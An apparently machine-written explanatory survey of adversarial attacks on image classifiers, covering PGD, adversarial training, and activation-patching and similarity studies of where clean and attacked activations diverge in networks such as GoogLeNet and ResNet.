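# Early and late layers in adversarial attacks on image classifiers: where the error arises and where to defend

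## Layers, adversarial examples and three questions about where the fault lies

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them more than a decade ago, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still treats the problem as open. Some researchers study where inside the classifier the mistake arises, since that might show where to put a defence.

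### From pixels to class scores

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before transformers took over. In the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs*, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain how such a network works, using a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes. The picture enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel.

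The first layer holds a set of small filters, each a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights in the lecture's example. The network places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, and records the sum of the products plus a constant. Then it slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats. A filter five pixels wide fits at 28 positions along a 32-pixel side, so each filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer treats like the colour channels of a new picture. Between layers, a function called ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Here "neuron" means one filter together with its map, and "activations"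 are the numbers that a layer produces.

At the end of the network, fully connected layers take weighted sums of their inputs and output one number per class, called a logit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the logits as the evidence for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability.

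Neurons at different depths respond to different things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) into families. GoogLeNet is a 22-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which are small striped filters that each respond to edges of one orientation and width. Curve detectors, each responding to curves of one orientation, appear a few layers in. By the fifth layer, some neurons detect boundaries between objects, and others crudely detect very small heads. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows neurons in later layers for wheels, palm trees and dog snouts, then for turtle shells and traffic lights. In the last block, most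 neurons no longer match any idea a person could name. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean rough thirds of the network's depth, counted from the image.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Let $x$ be the original (clean) image and $x+\delta$ the attacked image, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. An attack succeeds if the network's top class for $x+\delta$ is wrong and $\delta$ stays within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change. Common budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight.

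A white-box attacker has full access to the network, weights included, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: for each pixel value, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss. A black-box attacker has to manage with less, perhaps only the network's outputs. The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the standard benchmark attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their method. One step of it is

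$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The attacker takes the sign of the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ then clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the *original* image, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows. With a budget of $\epsilon = 8$ and a step size of $\alpha = 2$, a colour value that starts at 100 stays between 92 and 108 however many steps the attacker takes. In practice, the attack starts from a random point within the budget.

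Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner maximisation, and an ordinary training step on the resulting attacked image handles the outer minimisation.

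Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. An image should count only if no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it. Researchers can't test every such perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images still classified correctly, which Salvatore and colleagues point out gives only an upper bound. The measured accuracy also depends on the attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A standard network in the 2026 comparison by Salvatore and colleagues had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust of the four networks whose sample images they display reached about 71%.

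A defence can also score well through gradient masking, where it hides useful gradients from the attack although images that fool the classifier still exist. To avoid being misled by this, evaluators need an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### One claim, three questions

Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, restored single neurons in attacked runs of GoogLeNet and concluded that the network "parses clean and corrupted inputs similarly in its early layers" and differently only later. They reason that the clean and attacked images share edges and curves, so the early detectors respond to both in much the same way, and the mistake must arise in later layers. One might infer that the vulnerability lies in the later layers, and perhaps that the defence belongs there too.

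That short step runs together three different questions.

The divergence question is where in the network the activations for a clean image and its attacked version separate. Researchers run both images through the network and compare the activations layer by layer. Part of the result is known in advance. In a successful attack, the two images are almost identical at the input, because the attack's budget limits the change, but they get different labels at the output. The gap has to grow somewhere in between, so finding similar early activations and different late ones is little evidence of which layer is at fault. How the gap grows is more informative. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares the change at each layer with the change that harmless alterations of the image cause, and reports that the adversarial change can concentrate at a few transitions between layers instead of building up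 evenly.

The restoration question is where in the network restoring clean activations repairs the answer. To test this, researchers use activation patching. They run the network on the attacked image, overwrite some of its activations with those from a run on the clean image, and check whether the correct label comes back. The question is about cause and effect inside one fixed network.

The retraining question is which layers training must change to make the network robust. It is about other possible networks with different weights. The direct way to study it is to freeze some layers and train the rest on attacked images.

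### A toy network in which the answers differ

A made-up network separates cats from dogs with 100 early units and one late unit. Each early unit has the value 1.005 for a cat and 0.995 for a dog. The late unit adds up the hundred values and subtracts 100, and a positive result means "cat". An attacker whose budget allows a shift of 0.01 in each early unit takes a picture of a cat and lowers all hundred values by that amount.

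| Run | The 100 early units | Late unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | all 1.005 | +0.50 | cat |
| Attacked cat | all 0.995 | −0.50 | dog |
| Attacked, 1 early unit restored | 1 clean, 99 attacked | −0.49 | dog |
| Attacked, 51 early units restored | 51 clean, 49 attacked | +0.01 | cat |
| Attacked, late unit restored | all 0.995 | +0.50 | cat |

Each early unit has moved by only 1%, while the late unit has changed sign, so the divergence appears late. Restoring the late unit corrects the answer, while restoring any one early unit barely changes it, so testing units one at a time also locates the fault in the late layer. Retraining the late unit cannot help, however, because the attacked cat produces exactly the same hundred early values as a clean dog, and no later computation can tell them apart. The early layer has to change, for instance by detecting ear shape or another feature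 on which cats and dogs differ by far more than the attacker can shift.

A second network is identical except for a 101st early unit, which measures ear shape, with a value of 1.1 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, and has zero weight in the late unit. Every row of the table stays the same. Retraining the late unit alone is enough to fix this network, because with all the weight on ear shape, an attacked cat still has a value of 1.09 and an attacked dog has at most 0.91. The same retraining would not fix the first network, yet the two look alike on divergence and single-unit restoration.

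Experiments that only restore clean values in a corrupted run tend to find late components and miss the early ones they depend on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a late component C that works only if two earlier components, A and B, are both right. In the corrupted run both are wrong, so restoring just one of them doesn't repair the output. Restoring C does, because its clean value already reflects clean values of A and B. In the reverse experiment, putting a corrupted value of A, B or C into a clean run breaks the output. Restoration tests which components are *sufficient* to restore the answer, and the reverse experiment tests which are *necessary* to keep it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that patching one site at a time also makes interactions harder to see in language models. In 171 of 185 runs,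 an interaction between two sites was more than ten times as visible when the experimenters patched both together as when they patched one at a time.

### The same split in real networks

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, found something close to the toy case. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together through a stack of layers. Theirs had twelve, numbered from 0. Clean and attacked activations stayed very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and differed sharply in layers 9 to 11. They then identified neurons that mattered for attacked images but not for clean ones and scaled their activations down, to a tenth in the main experiments. Scaling them down in layer 0 alone gave high accuracy on attacked images, while doing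 so only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. With the full method, accuracy against 100 steps of PGD rose from 11.7% to 71.3% on a 100-class part of ImageNet.

So the effective place to intervene was early in the network, although the divergence was late. The figures don't prove that the defense is secure, since Islam and colleagues report no adaptive attack against the damping, but they do show that a late divergence can have an early remedy. They also conflict less with Rathi and Yu's result than they may seem to, because damping acts on many early neurons at once, and in the toy network, too, 51 early units could do what one could not. *DeepProv* (2025), which repairs trained networks by adjusting chosen layers, also got its largest gains from early layers, though not all of its models classify images.

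A similar gap between restoring activations and changing weights appears in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, located each by restoring activations, and then tried to overwrite it by editing the weights of one layer at a time. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding where restoration had located the fact raised that only to 94.8%. Overwriting a fact is a much smaller job than making a classifier robust, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that the layer where a repair works is the layer to retrain.

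The evidence on adversarial images therefore has to be sorted by the question each method can help answer. Similarity scores between clean and attacked activations measure divergence, and patching tests restoration. Evidence about retraining comes from experiments that hold some layers fixed during adversarial training, as *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) does. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of one inner layer, have to be treated separately because a layer can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts objects. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations with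 ones from a picture with a different count no longer changed the answer.

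## Restoring single neurons in an attacked network

Rathi and Yu studied GoogLeNet in a 2024 report for Stanford's course on deep learning for computer vision. For almost every image, the single neuron that helped most when restored was past the middle of the network. The measurements are believable, but they don't show that the error arises in the later layers, because restoring one neuron at a time mostly finds effects concentrated in a few neurons.

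### Three runs and a score

Rathi and Yu drew 256 random images from ImageNet's validation set, of which GoogLeNet labelled 74.22% correctly. For each image they picked a wrong label at random and used PGD to push the network towards it. The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so it could change each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255. That is probably small even for an ImageNet attack, but accuracy fell to 0%. In one example, the network recognised a sombrero with 91% confidence before the attack and labelled it a "magnetic compass" with 100% confidence afterwards.

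Activation patching then takes three runs of the same frozen network:

1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the clean image and stores the activation map of every neuron.
2. In the attacked run, the experimenter feeds in the attacked image and records the logits.
3. In the patched run, the experimenter feeds in the attacked image again but overwrites one neuron's map with the stored clean map. The later layers carry on from that mixture.

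In the patched run, the other neurons in the same layer and everything before them keep their attacked values. GoogLeNet's first layer has 64 neurons, for instance, so patching one leaves the other 63 at their attacked values.

To score a patch, Rathi and Yu compare two logits, one for the clean image's class $y_{cl}$ and one for the attack's target class $y_*$. In any run $r$, the logit difference is

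$$\mathrm{ld}_r = \mathrm{logit}_r(y_{cl}) - \mathrm{logit}_r(y_*)$$

It is positive when the network prefers the original class and negative when it prefers the target. The patch effect is the share of the damage that the patch repairs:

$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{\mathrm{ld}_{pt} - \mathrm{ld}_{*}}{\mathrm{ld}_{cl} - \mathrm{ld}_{*}}$$

The subscripts stand for the patched, attacked and clean runs. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the difference to its clean value. Suppose the difference is +10 in the clean run, −10 in the attacked run and −6 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 4 of the 20 lost points, an effect of 0.20, but the wrong class still scores higher. In general, an effect of 0.20 puts the correct class back ahead only if its lead in the clean run was more than four times the wrong class's lead in the attacked run.

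The formula comes from Zhang and Nanda (2023), *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They prefer logits to probabilities partly because a probability can't fall below zero. If an attack has already pushed the correct class's probability close to zero, a component that does further harm barely changes it. Small repairs are also hard to see, because a patch that closes a fifth of the gap may leave that probability close to zero.

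Activation patching takes a lot of computation because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out, every component needs a separate run. The standard PyTorch version of GoogLeNet has 7,280 convolutional filters, so patching each one for 256 images takes almost 1.9 million runs. Rathi and Yu cite the amount of computation as their reason for using so few images.

### The neuron that helps most

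For one image, the average patch effect over all neurons was 0.002, while a single neuron in layer 53 scored 0.208. Other images gave similar results. On average, the best neuron for an image scored 0.200 above the mean of all neurons.

Rathi and Yu also report that the best neuron's effect differs significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence because the largest of 7,280 values would almost always be above zero, even if no neuron mattered much. The best neuron's score in the example, about a hundred times the average, is better evidence.

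The layer numbers here count each convolution separately, which gives 57 layers instead of the 22 usually given for GoogLeNet, because most of the network consists of nine blocks that run several convolutions side by side. Of the 256 best neurons, 254 were in layer 32 or later, and 161 of those were in the final 15 layers. Layer 32 is in the fifth block, a little past the middle of the network, so the other 93 came from between the middle and the late layers.

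Later layers also have more filters, which would produce some of this pattern by chance. About 57% of the filters are in layer 32 or later, and about 35% are in the final 15 layers. If the best neurons were scattered at random over all filters, about 146 would be in the first group and 91 in the second. The actual counts are well above that, so the larger number of filters doesn't fully explain why the best neurons are concentrated in later layers.

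Rathi and Yu found no single neuron that responds to attacks in general, though they had hoped to. The 256 images had 184 different best neurons. They then attacked a single image towards 256 different target labels and found 54 different best neurons, with an average gain of 0.317. When they attacked 256 different images towards a single label, they found 87, with an average gain of 0.179. Neither the image nor the target label alone therefore determines the best neuron. Each of these tests used only one fixed image or one fixed label, so they can't show whether the image or the target label matters more.

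A short calculation for the last block suggests why both matter. The network averages each output neuron's map into one number $a_i$ and multiplies it by a fixed weight for each class. Restoring neuron $i$ therefore changes the logit difference by

$$(w_{i,cl} - w_{i,*})\,(a_i^{cl} - a_i^{*})$$

The first factor depends on the two classes, and the second on the image and the attack. A new target label changes both, so a different neuron may rank first. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks the last-layer neurons of a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer network) trained on CIFAR-10 by much the same product of activation and weight.

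In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of neurons important to the true class and raised those of neurons important to the class the network wrongly predicted. Failed attacks lowered both. The best neuron to restore therefore probably depends on both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

### Small circuits and rebuilt images

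In their second experiment, Rathi and Yu looked for circuits, small sets of connected neurons that account for the network's behaviour on some input. They adapted Automatic Circuit Discovery, an algorithm that starts with the whole network, patches the neurons that feed into each remaining neuron, and discards any whose patch effect falls below a threshold, here 0.1.

Most circuits had only two or three neurons, and the largest had 11. Almost all the neurons were in the final 20 layers, and again each image had its own circuit. Restoring a whole circuit had an average effect of 0.261, not much more than restoring the best single neuron. In the illustrated example, the network had classified an attacked image of a wooden spoon as an ox, and restoring the circuit made it classify the image as a wooden spoon again with 99.83% confidence. This must be an unusually good case, because an effect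 of 0.26 corrects the label only if the clean margin was almost three times the attacked one.

The search may find a different circuit for every image partly because the search itself is unstable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracted circuits of filters from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Circuits found by the usual patching methods often failed when the values patched into the rest of the network could vary over a continuous range. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also criticizes current discovery methods for lacking robustness, and proposes a way to certify that a circuit is stable.

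In the third experiment, Rathi and Yu used PGD to make small changes to the attacked image's pixels until the best neuron's activations came close to their clean values. GoogLeNet then classified 21.86% of the images correctly, up from 0%. They note that the method can't serve as a defence, since it needs the clean activations.

The result is also weaker evidence about the chosen neuron than it seems, because changing the pixels changes every layer, including the early ones. Of the rebuilt images, 22.66% got the same label as the clean image, 7.03% kept the attack's label, and about 70% got some third label, so the procedure was much better at breaking the attack than at restoring the right answer. Repeating it with a randomly chosen neuron would show how much of the 21.86% depends on picking the best one, but Rathi and Yu report no such comparison.

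### Why the best neuron doesn't show where the fault began

From the first experiment, Rathi and Yu infer that "PGD attacks exploit neurons in later layers", since patching early activations made little difference.

Patching every neuron in an early layer, unlike patching just one, completely undoes the attack. Suppose each layer receives input only from the layer before it, and every neuron in layer 1 is restored. Layer 2 then receives the same input as in the clean run and computes the same output, as does every later layer up to the logits, so the patch effect is 1. The same holds for restoring any other layer, or the pixels themselves, so every layer carries the full effect of the attack, however small the changes in its individual neurons.

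In networks with parallel branches or shortcuts, the experimenter has to restore everything that passes a given depth. In GoogLeNet, restoring one of the 57 convolutional layers may not be enough, so the whole output of a block has to be restored. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) used this to check its method. Restoring the complete output of the network's first stage, or of either of the next two blocks, reproduced the clean scores exactly in every case. Restoring one of two parallel branches often brought back the right answer too, but this doesn't show which branch matters more, and the study draws no conclusion about that.

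A toy case illustrates patching one neuron at a time. An early layer has 64 filters, like GoogLeNet's first layer, and the attack's effect is spread evenly across them. A late layer in the same network has many neurons, but only five carry the effect, in equal shares. The neurons' effects are additive, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Effect-carrying neurons restored | Patch effect in the early layer | Patch effect in the late layer |
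|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.50 | – |
| 64 | 1.00 | – |

Both layers carry the whole effect, but a search for the best single neuron will always pick a late one, with a score of 0.20, close to the average that Rathi and Yu found. It would do so even if the error arose entirely in the early layer and the late layer only summed its inputs. Single-neuron patching measures how concentrated the effect is at each depth, and a concentrated effect may have originated in any earlier layer.

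The circuit search has the same limitation, and its threshold makes it stricter. With a threshold of 0.1, the search would discard all 64 early filters in the toy network, because each scores only 0.016. The location of the circuits in the late layers therefore doesn't independently support the first experiment.

Rathi and Yu report an average effect of 0.002 for their example image, which fits an early effect spread thinly across many neurons. If single-neuron effects added up to 1 at every depth, the average over GoogLeNet's 7,280 filters would be between 0.0016 and 0.0029, depending on how much of the effect passes through the two-step branches inside the blocks. If neurons before layer 32 had no effect, the average could be at most about 0.0012. This check is rough because it uses one image and assumes that effects simply add.

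The effects of restoring single neurons add up in the last block, because the logits are a weighted sum of that block's outputs, but often not in earlier blocks, where nonlinear steps lie between the neurons and the logits. In GPT-2 XL, a language model, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several neighbouring layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. They suggest that the restored layers may perform part of the computation jointly, or may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow between them. Low scores for single early neurons are therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect of restoring a group of them.

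The network's design can also concentrate the effect of restoration in a few neurons. The high-scoring neuron in layer 53 belongs to a bottleneck, where 192 filters condense 832 incoming maps before passing the result to a wider layer of 384. Everything in that branch passes through relatively few neurons, so restoring any one of them can have a large effect.

The study shows that in GoogLeNet, from about the middle of the network onwards, single neurons account for sizeable shares of an attack's effect. It leaves open whether the early layers could have stopped the attack.

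### Attacked activations in a clean run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, ran the reverse experiment on three ordinarily trained networks. They set a few first-layer neurons to their attacked values, left the rest of that layer clean, and ran the remaining layers. The attack was Auto-PGD, a strengthened version of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for the two networks that classify photographs. They counted only images that the network classifies correctly when clean, so accuracy started at 100%.

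| Network and images | Neurons in the first layer | Neurons given attacked values | Fall in accuracy for the most damaging choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | up to 19% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 3 | 98% |
| EfficientNetV2, Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 32 | 4 | more than 50% |
| Small network, handwritten 3s and 7s | 16 | 7 | more than 70% |

In the CIFAR-10 network, giving three of the 16 first-layer neurons their attacked values was enough to make almost every answer wrong, even though the other 13 kept their clean values. Most of the 560 possible sets of three did little harm. An attack's effect can therefore be concentrated in a few neurons, even in the first layer, and the small changes there can matter a great deal.

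This doesn't prove that the fault is in the first layer. Giving all the neurons in any layer their attacked values would completely reproduce the attack, so the informative result is how few of the first layer's 16 neurons are enough. Coppola and Lee didn't repeat the experiment in later layers, where three neurons might also be enough. The networks also differ from GoogLeNet, whose first layer has four times as many filters as ResNet20's.

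How important the first layer looks also depends on whether an experiment adds attacked neurons or restores clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, most combinations of seven attacked neurons out of 16 had large effects on the output. Applying Rathi and Yu's method to the same network would mean restoring the three most harmful neurons in an attacked run. That would leave 13 attacked neurons, which would probably be enough to keep the answer wrong, so the layer could look unimportant.

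Accuracy is a coarse measure of a single neuron's effect. The worst single neuron lowered accuracy by 19 points, and the worst three together lowered it by far more than three times that. Some of the extra drop may come from a true interaction between neurons, but accuracy also ignores any change in the logits until the label flips. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploratory work, since a count of right answers can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to flip the label.

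That may explain another of Coppola and Lee's results. In the same test with two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump, accuracy collapsed only when almost all 16 neurons had attacked values. They conclude that these attacks spread their effect over more neurons. But both attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network, so they tend to stop just after the label flips. The image is then only barely misclassified, and leaving out even a few attacked neurons could restore the correct label. The ranking of neuron combinations by their effect on the logits was nearly the same for all three attacks, which fits this explanation. Coppola and Lee also found that the more harmful neurons tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify noise in the image.

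### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most useful addition to Rathi and Yu's study would be to restore neurons in growing groups. At each depth, the experimenter would rank the neurons by their individual effects, restore the top one, then the top two, and so on, and record how many it takes to bring back the right label. The total effect is bound to reach 1 at every depth, so the interesting result is how quickly it does. Attribution patching can produce the ranking with little compute. It estimates the effect of patching a neuron by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, so one backward pass covers all 7,280 neurons. Only the groups would then need full patched runs.

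The damping experiment by Islam and colleagues also used growing groups, starting with the last layer and adding one earlier layer at a time. Accuracy on attacked images stayed near zero until the group reached back to about layer 3, whereas damping layer 0 alone was enough to raise it. A search for the best single neuron could not find such a pattern.

A second test would check whether a patch improves the result merely by disrupting the network's computation. The attacked network is often almost certain of the wrong class, so disruption is likely to lower the wrong logit and improve the logit difference without repairing anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking the two logits separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated activations as a control. Here, the experimenter would take the neuron's values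 from a clean picture of something else. If activations from a sombrero and from a teapot both restore the sombrero label, the patch is disrupting the attack without restoring any information about hats. This possibility is worth checking because the reconstruction experiment produced a large share of third labels.

Newer work applies patching to other vision models, but not always with attacks. *Where To Look?* (2026) uses the same three runs and a similar normalised score on the image encoder of a vision-language model, with random noise in place of an adversarial perturbation. Its results can't be assumed to hold for attacks, because the choice of corruption can change where patching locates an effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect in GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with random noise as when they swapped in a related phrase.

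Path patching would come closer to showing where the error starts. It restores a neuron's clean value only along its connection to one chosen later neuron, which shows whether the first affects the second directly. It could test the chains of failure suggested by older studies of attacked images. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compared the critical neurons and connections for clean and attacked pictures of pandas, and traced the wrong label to a failure to detect the panda's ears, which in turn prevented the network from detecting its face. *Bluff* (2020) is an interactive tool for comparing such pathways. Li and colleagues object that extracting pathways is intricate and partly random, so the explanations can be unstable. If the panda explanation is right, giving the face neurons the clean output of the ear neurons, and changing nothing else, should make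 the network detect the face again.

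## Comparing clean and attacked activations layer by layer

Many researchers run a network on clean images and their attacked versions, and measure how far apart the activations are at each layer. Unlike activation patching, this does not intervene in the network. The most popular measure shows little difference in the early layers, while another shows a difference already after the first block. Both results can be right, because the two measures are sensitive to different kinds of change.

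### Centred kernel alignment

The popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. An experimenter runs $n$ images through a network and writes one layer's activations as a matrix $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each activation. A second matrix $Y$ holds the activations to compare them with, here those for the attacked versions of the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, the experimenter computes

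$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^{\top}),\,\mathrm{vec}(YY^{\top})\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the linear version, which almost everyone uses.

In the first form, $XX^{\top}$ is a table with a row and a column for every image, and each entry measures how similar the layer's responses to two images are. $YY^{\top}$ is the same table for the attacked images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors, so it is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. It never compares an attacked image directly with its clean version. If two dogs are close together and a truck is far away in the clean activations, the score is high when the same is true of the attacked activations,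 even if all three have moved elsewhere in the space.

Rotating all the activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, therefore does not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks can hold the same information with their neurons in a different order. The property causes some problems when the score is used on attacked images.

### High similarity early, almost none at the end

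In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (2022), Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues used CKA to compare activations on clean and attacked images at every layer. They trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255, and ResNet-50s on Imagenette and Imagewoof, two small subsets of ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one, attacking the test images with 20 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network correctly classified 94.9% of clean test images and none of the attacked ones, while the adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.6% and 44.2%.

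In the ordinary networks, the similarity between clean and attacked activations fell to almost zero by the final layer, as expected for an attack that always succeeds. More surprisingly, similarity on Imagenette and Imagewoof stayed high through as much as the first third of the network. Cianfarani and colleagues found the same trend across architectures and attack budgets, and concluded that even an ordinary network's early layers are robust to adversarial perturbations.

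In the adversarially trained networks, similarity stayed high until about the last ten layers, then dropped. The layer count includes pooling, normalisation and activation steps, so ten layers contain perhaps three or four convolutions. The CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so an attack can succeed even when clean and attacked activations remain similar through most of the network.

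Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, repeated the comparison with ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of their networks learned from labels, while others used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures. With every method, ordinary training produced the largest differences between clean and attacked activations towards the end of the network, and adversarial training reduced them.

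### The size of the change relative to the signal

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, used a more direct measure, the perturbation-to-signal ratio. For an image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$, the ratio at layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{PSR}_l=\frac{\|f_l(x)-f_l(x+\delta)\|_p}{\|f_l(x)\|_p}$$

where $f_l$ is the layer's output. With $p=2$, which they used for their plots, the norm is the ordinary length of a vector, so a ratio of 0.05 means that the attack has moved the output by 5% of its length. The ratio compares each attacked image with its own clean version and, unlike CKA, it includes any shift that all the images share.

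The networks were a small ResNet and a VGG (an older design without shortcuts between layers), both trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With ordinary training, the perturbation grew sharply as it passed through the layers, while adversarial training limited this growth. The difference in perturbation size between the two kinds of training widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that.

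That seems to clash with the CKA result, but part of the difference is a matter of scale. Bakiskan and colleagues plotted the average ratio in decibels, a logarithmic unit, so the gap shows how many *times* larger the relative change is in the ordinary network. Suppose a perturbation starts at 2% of the signal and doubles at each of six layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
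| Relative change | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | 128% |

Plotted in per cent, nearly all the growth seems to happen in the last two or three layers. Plotted in decibels, it is a straight line, and every layer contributes equally. Neither plot is wrong, but someone who has only seen the first would probably say that the early layers are unaffected. (Why perturbations grow at all is a separate question, for which there are several competing explanations.)

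A small ratio doesn't necessarily mean the change is harmless either. In the toy network of cats and dogs, the ratio is only about 1% in the early units and 200% in the late unit, yet that 1% is the whole difference between a cat and a dog. The early ratio is small because its denominator includes the large constant value that cats and dogs share.

The ratio also depends on the attack. If PGD fails because of gradient masking, the perturbation it finds may barely change the activations, making the network seem robust when the attack was just weak. Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they call the norm an approximate measure of the perturbation's remaining power.

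### Feature vectors that separate after the first block

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, looked at whether attacks produce activations that clean images never produce. At each position in a layer's activation maps, the values from all the filters form a feature vector describing that part of the image. Siddiqui and Breuel sampled 100 vectors from each of 1,000 images after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-50, then plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close.

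In the ordinary network, the clean and attacked vectors had substantially different distributions even after the first block, and after the fourth they hardly overlapped. This was true even of vectors that probably came from the background rather than the main object. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that an attack produces features that clean images lack, rather than turning the features of one class into those of another. In an adversarially trained network, the two distributions nearly matched, including the positions of individual peaks.

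Two other mapping methods, UMAP and TriMap, gave consistent results, and the separation appeared on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet, so it is unlikely to be an accident of t-SNE. Its size is harder to tell, because the overlap was judged from the plots rather than measured, and t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances. A small difference can split the map in two if it is consistent enough that attacked vectors mostly have other attacked vectors as neighbours.

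### How CKA can miss a consistent shift

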